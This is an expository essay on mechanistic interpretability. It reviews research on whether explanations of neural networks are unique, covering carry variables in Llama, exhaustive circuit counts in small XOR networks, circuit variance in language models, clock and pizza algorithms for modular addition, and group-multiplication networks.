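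If the base is 27 + 64 = 91, which needs a carry, and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which doesn't, copying the carry variable from source to base should turn 91 into 81. Llama3.1-8b gets over 99% of such sums right, but earlier researchers could not find the carry variable in it with rotations. Sutter and colleagues found a strong match with the slightly more flexible maps, which by the usual standard would count as finding the variable.

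They give three reasons for thinking that it isn't one. The first comes from plotting the two quantities that the linear map acts on. They moved randomly chosen sums to points all over this plane and recorded how the answer changed. The sums with and without a carry formed two separate clusters along one diagonal, both in a region where the answer did not change. Changes of +10 and −10 appeared only on either side of this region, along the other diagonal. Giving a sum that needs a carry both coordinates of a sum that doesn't would therefore leave its answer the same, whereas changing just one coordinate moves it out of the region and alters the answer. Similarly, swapping part of GPT-2's block had an effect that swapping all of it did not.

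For comparison, they made the same plot for genuine subject-verb agreement in pythia-1b. Sentences with singular subjects lay in the region that produced singular verbs, and those with plural subjects lay in the region that produced plural verbs, so a single direction could both separate the inputs and steer the output.

Their second reason is that the maps could make the carry control unrelated changes to the answer. They trained new maps to add or subtract another amount, from 1 to 9, instead of 10 when the carry changed. For every amount, the maps worked on at least 96.6% of test swaps, though no one thinks Llama adds 7, for example, when the ones digits sum to more than 9. The success for 10 is therefore very weak evidence for a carry variable, because the test would probably have succeeded even if Llama had no such variable. The match for 10 could still be real, since a model that did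 use a carry might allow the other matches too.

Third, they removed the two dimensions from layer 20 and let the model continue. Its accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions instead left it at 99.12% ± 0.13 over ten trials. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the two dimensions are enough to control the answer but not necessary for producing it. The model still adds well without them, though they may have a small role, since the drop is more than twice the variation among the random trials.

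They caution that a small drop does not prove that the model wasn't using the dimensions, because other parts of a language model can take over the work of a missing component. Removing a variable that the model is known to use would help to show how much compensation to expect. The three results also do not show that Llama has no carry variable. As Sutter and colleagues point out, the model might represent one non-linearly, in which case these maps would not find it.

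### What a false positive presupposes

A value-swapping test can give a false positive only if running an algorithm means more than passing the swaps. Otherwise, Llama would run the carry algorithm, and calling that algorithm a "parasite" would only express distaste. The worry about false positives is separate from the argument in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that many algorithms can fit the same network, because a match could be parasitic even if no other algorithm fitted.

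Sutter and colleagues hold that a faithful feature must accurately represent the reasoning behind a prediction, and that passing the swaps is necessary but not sufficient. They don't say in general what makes two directions causally independent, but they offer two conditions, either of which they think should normally be enough.

One condition is that the two properties be conceptually distinct and causally unrelated in the training data, as a subject's gender and a verb's number are. A competent model should process such properties separately. This expectation is reasonable, but the model being tested may not meet it. It may have wrongly learned to connect gender with verb number, which is the kind of error interpretability researchers hope to discover. The condition also doesn't help with addition, because the carry and the tens digit of the answer are related.

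The other condition concerns the network. Two directions are independent if moving the activations along the discriminative direction doesn't affect the boundary that the steering direction sets between outputs. Intervening on the network can test this, and the result doesn't depend on what the investigator wants to know. The condition holds exactly in the thought experiment, because changing the gender neuron alone never changes the verb. Rotating the axes or renaming the quantities can't alter that fact, which makes the claim "this model uses gender to choose the verb" false even though a swap test supports it.

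The condition is harder to apply in trained models. Few directions have no effect, so a researcher must decide how small an effect to ignore and which outputs to consider. For example, gender affects the choice between "he" and "she" even if it doesn't affect the verb. Sutter and colleagues also accept that two directions can interact while the model offsets the interaction in ordinary runs, so failing the condition doesn't prove that a variable is genuine.

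Even where the condition works, it can rule out some algorithms and still leave more than one. For example, the network that outputs the sum of x + 2 and x passes the swap tests for two different algorithms. Both intermediate values vary with the input and affect the output in ordinary runs, so neither algorithm is parasitic.

Someone who thinks networks run several algorithms can therefore accept everything Sutter and colleagues found. The false positives count against the view that all algorithms that pass the swaps are equally good, because an algorithm can pass through a connection the network doesn't use. They also limit how far the answer can depend on a researcher's purpose. An engineer who only wants to change Llama's sums can use the parasitic direction, but that doesn't make the direction part of how Llama adds.

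## Counting every explanation of very small networks

Researchers can easily design a network that passes swap tests for two algorithms, but such examples don't show how often trained networks do. Finding out requires trying every candidate explanation, which is possible only for tiny networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and three colleagues trained networks with as few as four hidden units on simple logical functions and counted the explanations that met the usual standards. They asked whether explanations are identifiable, borrowing the statistical term for a model whose parameters the data determine uniquely. An explanation of a network is identifiable if no other explanation meets the same standard.

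Two explanations count as incompatible here if they propose different algorithms, or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Only the first kind of incompatibility would count against the one-algorithm view, since a network can run one algorithm and still contain a spare copy of a step. The totals include both kinds, so a large total doesn't by itself mean that a network runs many algorithms.

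### Two search strategies

One strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. A circuit here is any subset of units and connections with a path from the inputs to the output. The researchers delete everything else, run what remains as a separate network, and measure the circuit error. This is the share of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the full network's. A circuit with no errors is called "perfect".

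They then look for a logic gate that each unit in the circuit could be computing. A gate's output is true or false, while an activation can be any number, so an interpretation needs a cut-off for each unit, with activations above it counting as true and those below it as false. The mapping is consistent if applying the cut-offs to one layer and then the gates gives the same answer as running the network to the next layer and applying the cut-offs there. For example, a unit can count as AND only if its activation is above its cut-off exactly when both units that feed it are above theirs.

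The other strategy is to propose an algorithm, written as a logical formula, then look for units that could hold the results of its intermediate gates. The researchers searched the possible sets of units and accepted a match only if its IIA was 100%. This standard is stricter than circuit error, which compares only outputs, or consistency, which compares only values that arise when the circuit runs normally.

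### Explanations of XOR

The main example is XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Two familiar formulas for it are "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "(A and not B) or (B and not A)". The first has "A or B" and "not (A and B)" as its intermediate gates, and the second has "A and not B" and "B and not A".

| A | B | A or B | not (A and B) | A and not B | B and not A | XOR |
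|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | true | false | false | false |
| false | true | true | true | false | true | true |
| true | false | true | true | true | false | true |
| true | true | true | false | false | false | false |

Swapping the labels "true" and "false" can't turn one pair of gates into the other. "A or B" is true for three of the four inputs, while "A and not B" is true for only one. Swapping the labels on the output of "A or B" gives a gate that is true only when both inputs are false, and "A and not B" is false for that input. The two formulas therefore describe different computations inside a network.

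The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR. It contained 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. For the algorithm-first search, they tried only two candidate formulas of their own choosing. Both fitted perfectly, and together they had 159 minimal mappings. (Restricting the count to minimal mappings avoids counting nested versions of the same mapping separately.)

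They then trained many more networks on XOR and other functions of two inputs. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and of minimal mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

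The number of explanations grew with width, but it fell as the researchers trained networks with three units in each hidden layer on more functions at once, up to four. Beyond four functions, the change was not statistically significant. This fits the idea that spare capacity causes much of the multiplicity, since a network that computes more functions has fewer units to spare. Language models are far larger than these networks but also do far more, so we can't infer from the growth with width whether they have more explanations per task or fewer.

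Imperfect training does not seem to be the reason the networks have several explanations. Training them to a much lower error modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, but did not significantly change the number of places where each one fitted. Adding noise to the inputs during training cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations.

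The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Two of its layers have 128 units each, too many for an exhaustive search, so they searched only the last part of the network, using the activations that the earlier layers produced for the training images as its inputs. They found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network must have at least that many. This extends the result to more realistic inputs, but not really to larger networks, because the part they searched has two hidden layers of three units, like the XOR network. They counted only circuits in this experiment and did not look for algorithms.

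### How different the explanations are

Some features of the method make the totals too low. In the main experiments, the researchers examined only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components, because there were too many others to check. The circuit-first search also assigned each gate to a single unit, so it missed gates that several units compute together. The researchers did not count swaps of "true" and "false" as new interpretations, so relabelling does not inflate the number of circuit interpretations.

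But many of the explanations counted barely compete with each other. If adding a connection to a perfect circuit leaves its answers unchanged, the larger circuit is perfect too, and both are counted. Running a circuit alone is also a weak test, partly because XOR has only four combinations of inputs to get right. Deleting the rest of the network also changes what the remaining units receive, so a perfect circuit shows what part of the network can do, which may not be what that part does when the whole network runs.

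Interpretations can be nearly identical too. The researchers describe another XOR network in detail, with 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations, and list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. In all 24, one unit in the first hidden layer computes "not both" (at least one input is false) and another computes "neither" (both are false). The two units can swap functions between interpretations because each has three levels of activation, for zero, one and two true inputs. A cut-off between the levels for one and two true inputs gives "not both", and a cut-off between the levels for zero and one gives "neither". Shagrir's device with three voltage ranges could be read as AND or OR for the same reason.

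There are two workable ways to set the cut-offs in the first layer and three in the second, which makes six combinations. Each combination has four versions, which differ only in how a gate would respond to values that never occur together. For instance, one second-layer unit can be interpreted either as copying "not both" or as computing "not both, or neither". These gates give different outputs only when "neither" is true and "not both" is false, which is impossible. On the inputs the network can receive, the 24 interpretations therefore amount to only six different accounts of what its units compute.

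A defender of the one-algorithm view could go further and replace all six with a single algorithm that counts the true inputs and returns "true" if there is exactly one. Its variables would have three values instead of two. The researchers excluded such algorithms by considering only logic gates, but the network doesn't require that restriction. However, this circuit had unusually few interpretations, so others may have more serious rival interpretations.

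The algorithm-first search, which applies a stricter standard, found fewer algorithms, but on average still more than one. In the same network, only four of 56 formulas for XOR passed. Two of them combine "A or B" with "not both", and differ only in which gates they negate. The other two do the same and then combine the result with "A or B" again, which doesn't change the answer. None of the four uses "A and not B". Networks in the researchers' basic set-up had an average of 2.7 formulas that passed, each with about 2.8 minimal mappings.

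The places where a formula fits can also reveal what it leaves out. In this network, the first hidden layer has three units, which we can call P, Q and R. The formula "(A or B) and not both" passes with "A or B" in P and "not both" in R, and it also passes with "A or B" in Q and "not both" in R. Two swaps show that this is possible only if R carries more than "not both":

- Start with both inputs false, and copy P from a run where only B is true. "A or B" becomes true, so the network must output "true".
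- Start with only B true, and copy Q from a run where both inputs are false. "A or B" becomes false, so the network must output "false".

After both swaps, P has the activation it takes when only B is true, and Q has the one it takes when both inputs are false, so only R can account for the different outputs. "Not both" is true in both cases, so the network must be using a difference in R's activation that the formula ignores. R has three activation levels, and its activation differs between zero true inputs and one. The formula passes every swap in both places but doesn't fully explain how the network gets its answer.

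The counts show that the usual standards do not guarantee a unique explanation, even in networks small enough to search completely, though some other reasonable standard might. This is a reason to want a stricter one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give a causal justification for leaving out any component.

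### Circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can repeat a search and see whether it finds the same circuit. Different results don't necessarily mean that the model has several equally good explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper from the same group, distinguishes estimation error, where results vary because of limited data or the search settings, from non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well.

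In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much the circuits found in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B vary. They defined the overlap of two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. When they resampled the example sentences and repeated the search, the average overlap was 0.56. Changing the settings could have a much larger effect. In one Llama model, a circuit for naming a later year than the one in the prompt had an overlap of 0.086 with a typical circuit, and one for indirect object identification, the name task, had 0.071.

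They point out that this instability is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it. The result for names is especially weak evidence that there are several good explanations, because that circuit was itself a poor one, disagreeing with the full model on 69% of inputs. The circuit for years disagreed on 20%.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found circuits that work much better. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit that could do the name task with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both scored the right name higher every time. Across 20 searches with the penalty, the circuits' average accuracy was 99.6%, and only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

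They also prove that such circuits should exist if the model's components contribute to its answer in a roughly linear way. The contributions then roughly add up, and even 20 connections have over a million subsets, so some subsets are bound to have nearly the same sum. Small differences between sums don't change the answer as long as the model prefers the right name by a large enough margin. This argument shows why there can be many circuits, but it doesn't show that they carry out different steps.

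Chen and colleagues think that these circuits are all active when the model runs normally, but one of their results makes this doubtful. When they deleted only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place. The 96 shared connections may be essential, or the second circuit may work only when the rest of the model is inactive. Deleting so many connections may also have disrupted the model in ways that have little to do with names.

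*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example of that kind of disruption. Setting 12 neurons to zero in a small Qwen model reduced its preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, so the model depended on them even though they didn't appear to carry information about any particular city.

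There is also some evidence of a shared core in GPT-2. Three connections that form a single path from input to output did the name task with 86.7% accuracy on their own. Removing them from the circuits that Chen and colleagues had found reduced average accuracy to 52.3%, and no search that excluded all three found a circuit that reached 80%. Chen and colleagues still deny that the core is essential. Removing any one of the three connections from the full model lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, and when they treated the two orders of the names as separate tasks, they found good circuits for each order that didn't use the core. Whether the core is essential therefore depends partly on whether the two orders count as one task.

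Researchers can test every subset of neurons in a language model if they first choose a small group. Yavuz chose 12 neurons at a time and tested all 4,096 subsets on two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" Copying in the neurons' activations from a question about the first step could make the model prefer "France" to "Paris". Among the questions where copying all 12 had this effect, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce it on 3 of 10 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

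These subsets need not belong to different algorithms. Adding up the neurons' separate effects and scaling the total down somewhat predicted a subset's effect fairly well. Changing the answer may therefore only require enough neurons that push in the same direction. Separate subsets also appeared in 13 of the 15 cases where the model favored the right answer only slightly, compared with 4 of the 13 where it favored the right answer more strongly. Yavuz chose the cutoff between these two groups after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation.

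The best evidence that different circuits can carry out the same computation comes from Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied a copying task in which a model reads a sequence such as "A B C D", then some unrelated words, then "A B C", and must continue with "D". They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but the connections specific to one range of word frequencies also helped with words from the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared across most ranges were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When they swapped internal values between runs with common and rare words, they found that the values were interchangeable.

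Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small models to copy a word after one cue and give a memorised answer after another. The tests distinguished the two. They conclude that a search picks one circuit from a class that all do the same thing. If so, variation among circuits is no more evidence against the one-algorithm view than reordering a network's units is. However, they did not look for differences between positions in the text or within components, and showing that circuits are interchangeable does not establish which algorithm they carry out.

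Changing the form of a sentence may affect which circuit is found more than changing its words does. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one variant of a task often fail on another, and that for some pairs of variants neither circuit works on the other's examples. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that better scoring could reduce the variation from resampling, but that the variation from rephrasing was hard to reduce. However, Méloux and colleagues found more overlap after paraphrasing prompts (0.80) than after resampling (0.56).

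The level of detail also affects how consistent and task-specific a circuit is. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components are consistent across examples of a task but overlap heavily with the circuits for other tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons are more specific to their task, but few of the neurons recur from one example to the next.

A model that handles different phrasings differently could still run one algorithm that starts by checking the form of the sentence. But researchers usually look for the algorithm behind a task, and they decide which sentences belong to it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* proposes instead defining a task as the set of examples that use the same circuit. The grouping would then depend on the model, but "one circuit per task" would be true by definition, so finding one circuit for such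 a task would not be evidence of uniqueness.

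## Networks trained on modular and group arithmetic

One account could still explain a network far better than the rest, even if the network has thousands of perfect circuits. The strongest candidates for such an account come from small networks trained on arithmetic. The tasks have exact mathematical descriptions, and several research groups have studied the same kinds of network down to individual weights. These groups have disagreed about what they found, and other researchers have tried to merge their accounts.

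### Adding numbers by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind most language models, on modular addition. The network reads two numbers from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 112 + 3 gives 2. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

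Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network treats numbers as angles. If there are p numbers, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 360° × k/p. The whole number k is the frequency, which fixes how far apart neighbouring numbers lie on the circle. The method has four steps:

1. Replace a with cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b with cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Combine them into the point for the sum, using cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
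3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. Add up the scores for several frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

The score reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, because a+b−c is then zero or a multiple of p, which makes the angle a whole number of turns.

On a clock with 12 numbers, 10 + 5 should give 3. With k = 1, the angles are 300° and 150°. The cosines are 0.5 and −0.866, and the sines are −0.866 and 0.5. Step 2 gives

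cosine: 0.5 × (−0.866) − (−0.866) × 0.5 = 0

sine: (−0.866) × (−0.866) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1

This is the point at 90°, where 3 lies. The number 3 gets a score of 1, but 2 and 4 each get 0.866, so a little noise could change the answer. A second frequency, k = 5, puts neighbouring numbers 150° apart. The total for 3 is then 2, while the totals for 2 and 4 are 0.866 − 0.866 = 0. The next highest total is now 1, shared by the numbers 1 and 5. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

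### The evidence for rotation

They supported this account in several ways:

- Periodic patterns: They split the network's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its inputs, into waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a sizeable presence, and later parts of the network used five of them. The attention heads, hidden units and output scores were periodic too.
- Weights: The weights from the hidden units to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Along these directions, the activations matched cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), which explained 93% to 98% of their variance.
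- Single units: For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a formula with one frequency explained over 85% of the variance.
- Ablations, or removals: Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores sharply increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Removing everything else cut the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten directions from the hidden activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than treating all 113 answers as equally likely (about 4.73).

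Replacing the 433 units with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. The network did better without the parts the account leaves out, which suggests those parts are mostly noise and not a second method. This is much stronger evidence than finding a circuit that gives the right outputs on four inputs.

It shows less about how the network carries out step 2, which requires products such as cos(wa)cos(wb). Weighted sums alone can't multiply two inputs, but attention can, because it scales the information from one position by an amount that depends on other positions, and ReLU can approximate a product. Nanda and colleagues attributed this step to the attention and hidden layers together, and the later dispute is largely about what happens in those layers.

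At successive stages of training, they also measured the network's loss on the training pairs with the five frequencies removed. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, this loss rose while the intact network's loss on the same pairs stayed flat. The network was gradually replacing memorised answers with rotation, and for thousands of passes it relied on both. The two parts work differently and can succeed or fail separately, though one can still call the mixture a single algorithm. By about 14,000 passes, training had removed most of the memorised part, so the finished network is better evidence for a single algorithm than the network partway through training.

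### The clock and the pizza

Zhong and colleagues named the rotation method the "clock" and asked whether similar networks always learn it. They compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was constant, training both on addition that wraps around at 59. Constant attention gives the inputs the same weight whatever their values, so it can't multiply them together.

The constant-attention network learned circles too, but it seemed to use them differently. In the procedure that Zhong and colleagues call the "pizza", the network takes the midpoint between the points for a and b. Its coordinates are

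cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The lines for different sums divide the disc into slices, and the network has to work out which slice the midpoint is in. It can do this with absolute values, which ReLU provides easily, since the absolute value of u is ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u). If the midpoint is (x, y), two differences of absolute values give a point in the direction of the answer:

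first coordinate: abs(x) − abs(y)

second coordinate: (abs(x+y) − abs(x−y)) / √2

This works because abs(cos t) − abs(sin t) is close to cos 2t, so taking the difference roughly doubles the midpoint's angle. The table shows two pairs that add up to 3 on the 12-number clock, with k = 1.

| Pair | Clock: combined point | Pizza: midpoint | Pizza: after the absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (0, 1) | (0.68, 0.68) | (0, 0.97) |
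| 10 and 5 | (0, 1) | (−0.18, −0.18) | (0, 0.26) |

Both procedures end in the direction of 3, but the pizza's final point is much closer to the centre for 10 and 5, which are nearly opposite each other. For exact opposites such as 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre, which carries no information about the sum. The pizza's score for an answer is roughly the clock's score multiplied by the absolute value of cos(w(a−b)/2), so the pizza's confidence depends on how far apart the inputs are.

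Zhong and colleagues tested this prediction on single circles. In the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the clock formula about 75%. With only one circle left, this network got 32.8% of answers right and failed completely at certain distances between the inputs. With three circles it reached 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another. The standard network reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on the distance.

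They also introduced two measures for classifying networks automatically. Gradient symmetricity compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. The pizza adds the two embeddings first, so the responses should be identical. The clock multiplies the embeddings together, so the responses generally differ. Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference a−b, divided by its spread among all pairs. It is near 0 if the difference determines the score.

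| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention (pizza) | 99.37% | 0.17 |
| Standard attention (clock) | 33.36% | 0.85 |

These results support the view that there is a fact about which algorithm a network runs. Two procedures for computing the same function led to different predictions about the same network, and the measurements fit one of them better.

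### Networks between the two procedures

Zhong and colleagues varied the mix of constant and learned attention and found a fairly sharp change from the pizza algorithm to the clock as the share of learned attention rose. Wider networks needed a larger share before they changed. But the architecture did not determine the result, since after several tries they obtained a very wide network with fully learned attention that met both criteria for a pizza. In another run with learned attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded.

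Some networks may use certain circles as clocks and others as pizzas, which Zhong and colleagues inferred from the gradual change in their measures. The pizza network also had three extra circles, on which numbers that were nearly opposite on a main circle became neighbours. These could compensate for the pizza's weakness on such pairs, but they had little effect by the end of training. The three main circles alone reached 99.7% accuracy, while the three extra ones alone reached 16.7%.

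Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task met the standard for circular embeddings, and no more than 12% of those with two, three or four layers did. Zhong and colleagues found lines and more complicated curves among the others and left these for future work. Their comparison between clocks and pizzas therefore covers a minority of the networks they trained. However, the standard was strict, and a network could miss it just because its main directions mixed several frequencies.

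### One template for both

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are two ways of carrying out one "abstract algorithm". They compare it to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of connections, which programmers can implement with different data structures.

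Their template is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can be used to add 10 and 5 on the 12-number clock. The sum, 15, leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3, as do 0, 3, 6 and 9 on the clock. It leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, as do 3, 7 and 11. Each of these two sets is a coset, a set of numbers spaced evenly around the clock. Only 3 is in both, so 3 is the answer. The theorem guarantees a unique answer because 3 and 4 have no common factor greater than 1 and multiply to 12.

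A wave can pick out a set of equally spaced numbers. With 12 numbers, a wave of frequency 4 repeats every three numbers, so its value depends only on the remainder after division by 3. With 13 numbers, no such wave repeats before the 13 numbers run out, because 13 is prime. But a cosine of frequency 4 is still positive at 0, 3, 6 and 9, where its values are 1, 0.89, 0.57 and 0.12. McCracken and colleagues call an equally spaced set like this an "approximate coset". In their template, the network takes a few frequencies, uses units at each frequency to pick out approximate cosets that contain the answer, and adds up the results. The right answer gets the highest score because it is the only number in every set.

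They also calculated how many frequencies this takes. Suppose a network adds up cosine scores for m frequencies chosen at random. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every other answer by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the number of possible answers. For n = 59, five frequencies are enough for a 90% chance of a margin above 0.1m. For n = 5,900, nine are enough. In clocks, pizzas and plain layered networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of n. One exception was networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, which used about n/2 frequencies.

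To test the template, McCracken and colleagues replaced first-layer units with fitted waves, and accuracy generally stayed the same across many training settings. In plain networks, they could replace the units in every layer with sums of a wave in a and a wave in b. In deeper transformers, they also needed waves in a+b after the first layer. The networks therefore have much in common, but the template does not account for this difference in their later layers.

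The template may also be too permissive. McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to learn the exact theorem when n has suitable factors. The networks did prefer frequencies that divide n, but they often learned only one such frequency alongside others that don't divide n. The researchers saw no meaningful difference between the two sorts of unit and widened the definition to include both. An approximate coset can be of almost any length, and any unit that applies ReLU to a single wave automatically picks one out. The main empirical finding is therefore that the units compute waves, which Nanda and colleagues had already reported for their network. The template adds an explanation of why a handful of frequencies is enough. A network that memorised its answers wouldn't fit the template, but the clock and pizza algorithms both would.

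### A shared shape inside clocks and pizzas

Several of the same researchers then made a stronger claim in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They argue that networks with constant attention and networks with learned attention run the same algorithm in the same form, and that the pure clock does not arise in practice.

Their argument starts from the value that a first-layer unit receives before ReLU, which is close to cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ). The shifts φ and ψ are fixed for each unit. If they are equal, this becomes

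(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

The expressions in brackets are twice the coordinates of the midpoint, so a group of such units receives only the midpoint, as in the pizza algorithm. If the shifts are unrelated, the group receives the points for a and b separately, and the possible combinations form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case matches the clock algorithm that Zhong and colleagues described, in which attention has already produced the point for a+b.

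Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues published. In both, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance in the activations of a group of units with the same frequency, and the activations formed a disc. They also trained hundreds of one-layer networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each unit most. The results for constant and learned attention were very similar, though the difference was statistically significant. In networks that placed the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them, the activations formed a torus.

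If the clock network's hidden units receive midpoints, then attention does not complete the addition, and the merger corrects a mistake about that network. The merger counts less against the account by Nanda and colleagues, who assigned the multiplication to attention and the hidden layer together, because ReLU could still turn midpoints into something close to cos(w(a+b)).

Similar inputs to the hidden layer also don't guarantee similar processing afterwards. Zhong and colleagues measured large differences between networks in how the output scores depend on the distance between the two numbers. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that the clock network's units, like the pizza's, respond most strongly when the two numbers are close together, so the networks may differ less than the original measures suggest. But they trained most of their networks with different settings, including more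 data and another way of penalising large weights, so these networks may not represent the ones that Zhong and colleagues classified.

They go further and treat the torus and the disc as versions of one algorithm, because adding the points for a and b turns the torus into the disc. But the addition discards the order of the numbers. On the disc, 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 have the same midpoint, so no alignment map could recover which number came first. On the torus, a researcher can change the first number and leave the second alone. An algorithm with a separate variable for each number could therefore pass a swap test in the torus network and fail one in the disc network. Whether the two networks run the same algorithm depends on whether that difference matters.

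Two more papers add to the evidence that networks share components. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes two-dimensional circles as a consistent finding across studies of modular addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that an image-generating model trained to add numbers shown as pictures also combines periodic features through trigonometric identities. The clock and pizza algorithms both use circles and trigonometry, so neither finding shows which of the two a network runs.

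### Multiplication in groups

A similar dispute arose over a harder kind of arithmetic, which combines the operations in a group. A group is a collection of operations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as one operation in the collection, and every operation can be undone by one in the collection. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group. A network trained on this group reads two rearrangements, x and y, and must name the one that has the same effect as doing them in turn.

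Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the rotation method to this task. A matrix, or grid of numbers, can represent each operation, so that multiplying the matrices for x and y gives the matrix for the combined operation. On their account, the network turns x and y into matrices, multiplies them, and gives each candidate z a score that is highest when z matches the product. Modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and the score is cos(w(a+b−c)) times a constant.

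Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network on the same task and described it as working by elimination. Each hidden unit adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y. The two numbers cancel when the combined rearrangement belongs to a particular set, such as the 24 rearrangements that move the first object to third place. Otherwise, the unit can become active, and it then favours the answers outside the set. Together, many units with different sets eliminate all but one answer.

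In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 networks on rearrangements of five objects and found the patterns behind both accounts in every one. But the matrix account didn't explain how ReLU multiplies the matrices, and the coset account left much about the weights unspecified, including details that affect the network's accuracy.

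Their own account explains how the units work together. The networks use a small set of vectors that the matrices only shuffle among themselves. With four objects, for example, the vectors can point to the corners of a tetrahedron, and every rearrangement moves corners onto corners. With five objects, the simplest set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each hidden unit corresponds to an ordered pair of vectors, b and b′, and adds the following to the score of z:

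−(b · ρ(z)b′) × ReLU(b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′)

Here ρ(x) is the matrix for x, the dot multiplies two vectors to give a number, and a is a fixed vector that all the units in the set share. Because the matrices only shuffle the vectors, the sum over all pairs depends only on the operation "undo x, do z, undo y" (in the group's order of multiplication). When z is the right answer, this operation does nothing. An ideal network of this kind therefore works equally well on all inputs, so checking one input pair is enough to check them all.

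Unlike the matrix account, this account also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional set of matrices much more often than another of the same size. The smallest set of vectors has five members for the common one and ten for the rare one, so the complete circuits need 25 and 100 units respectively.

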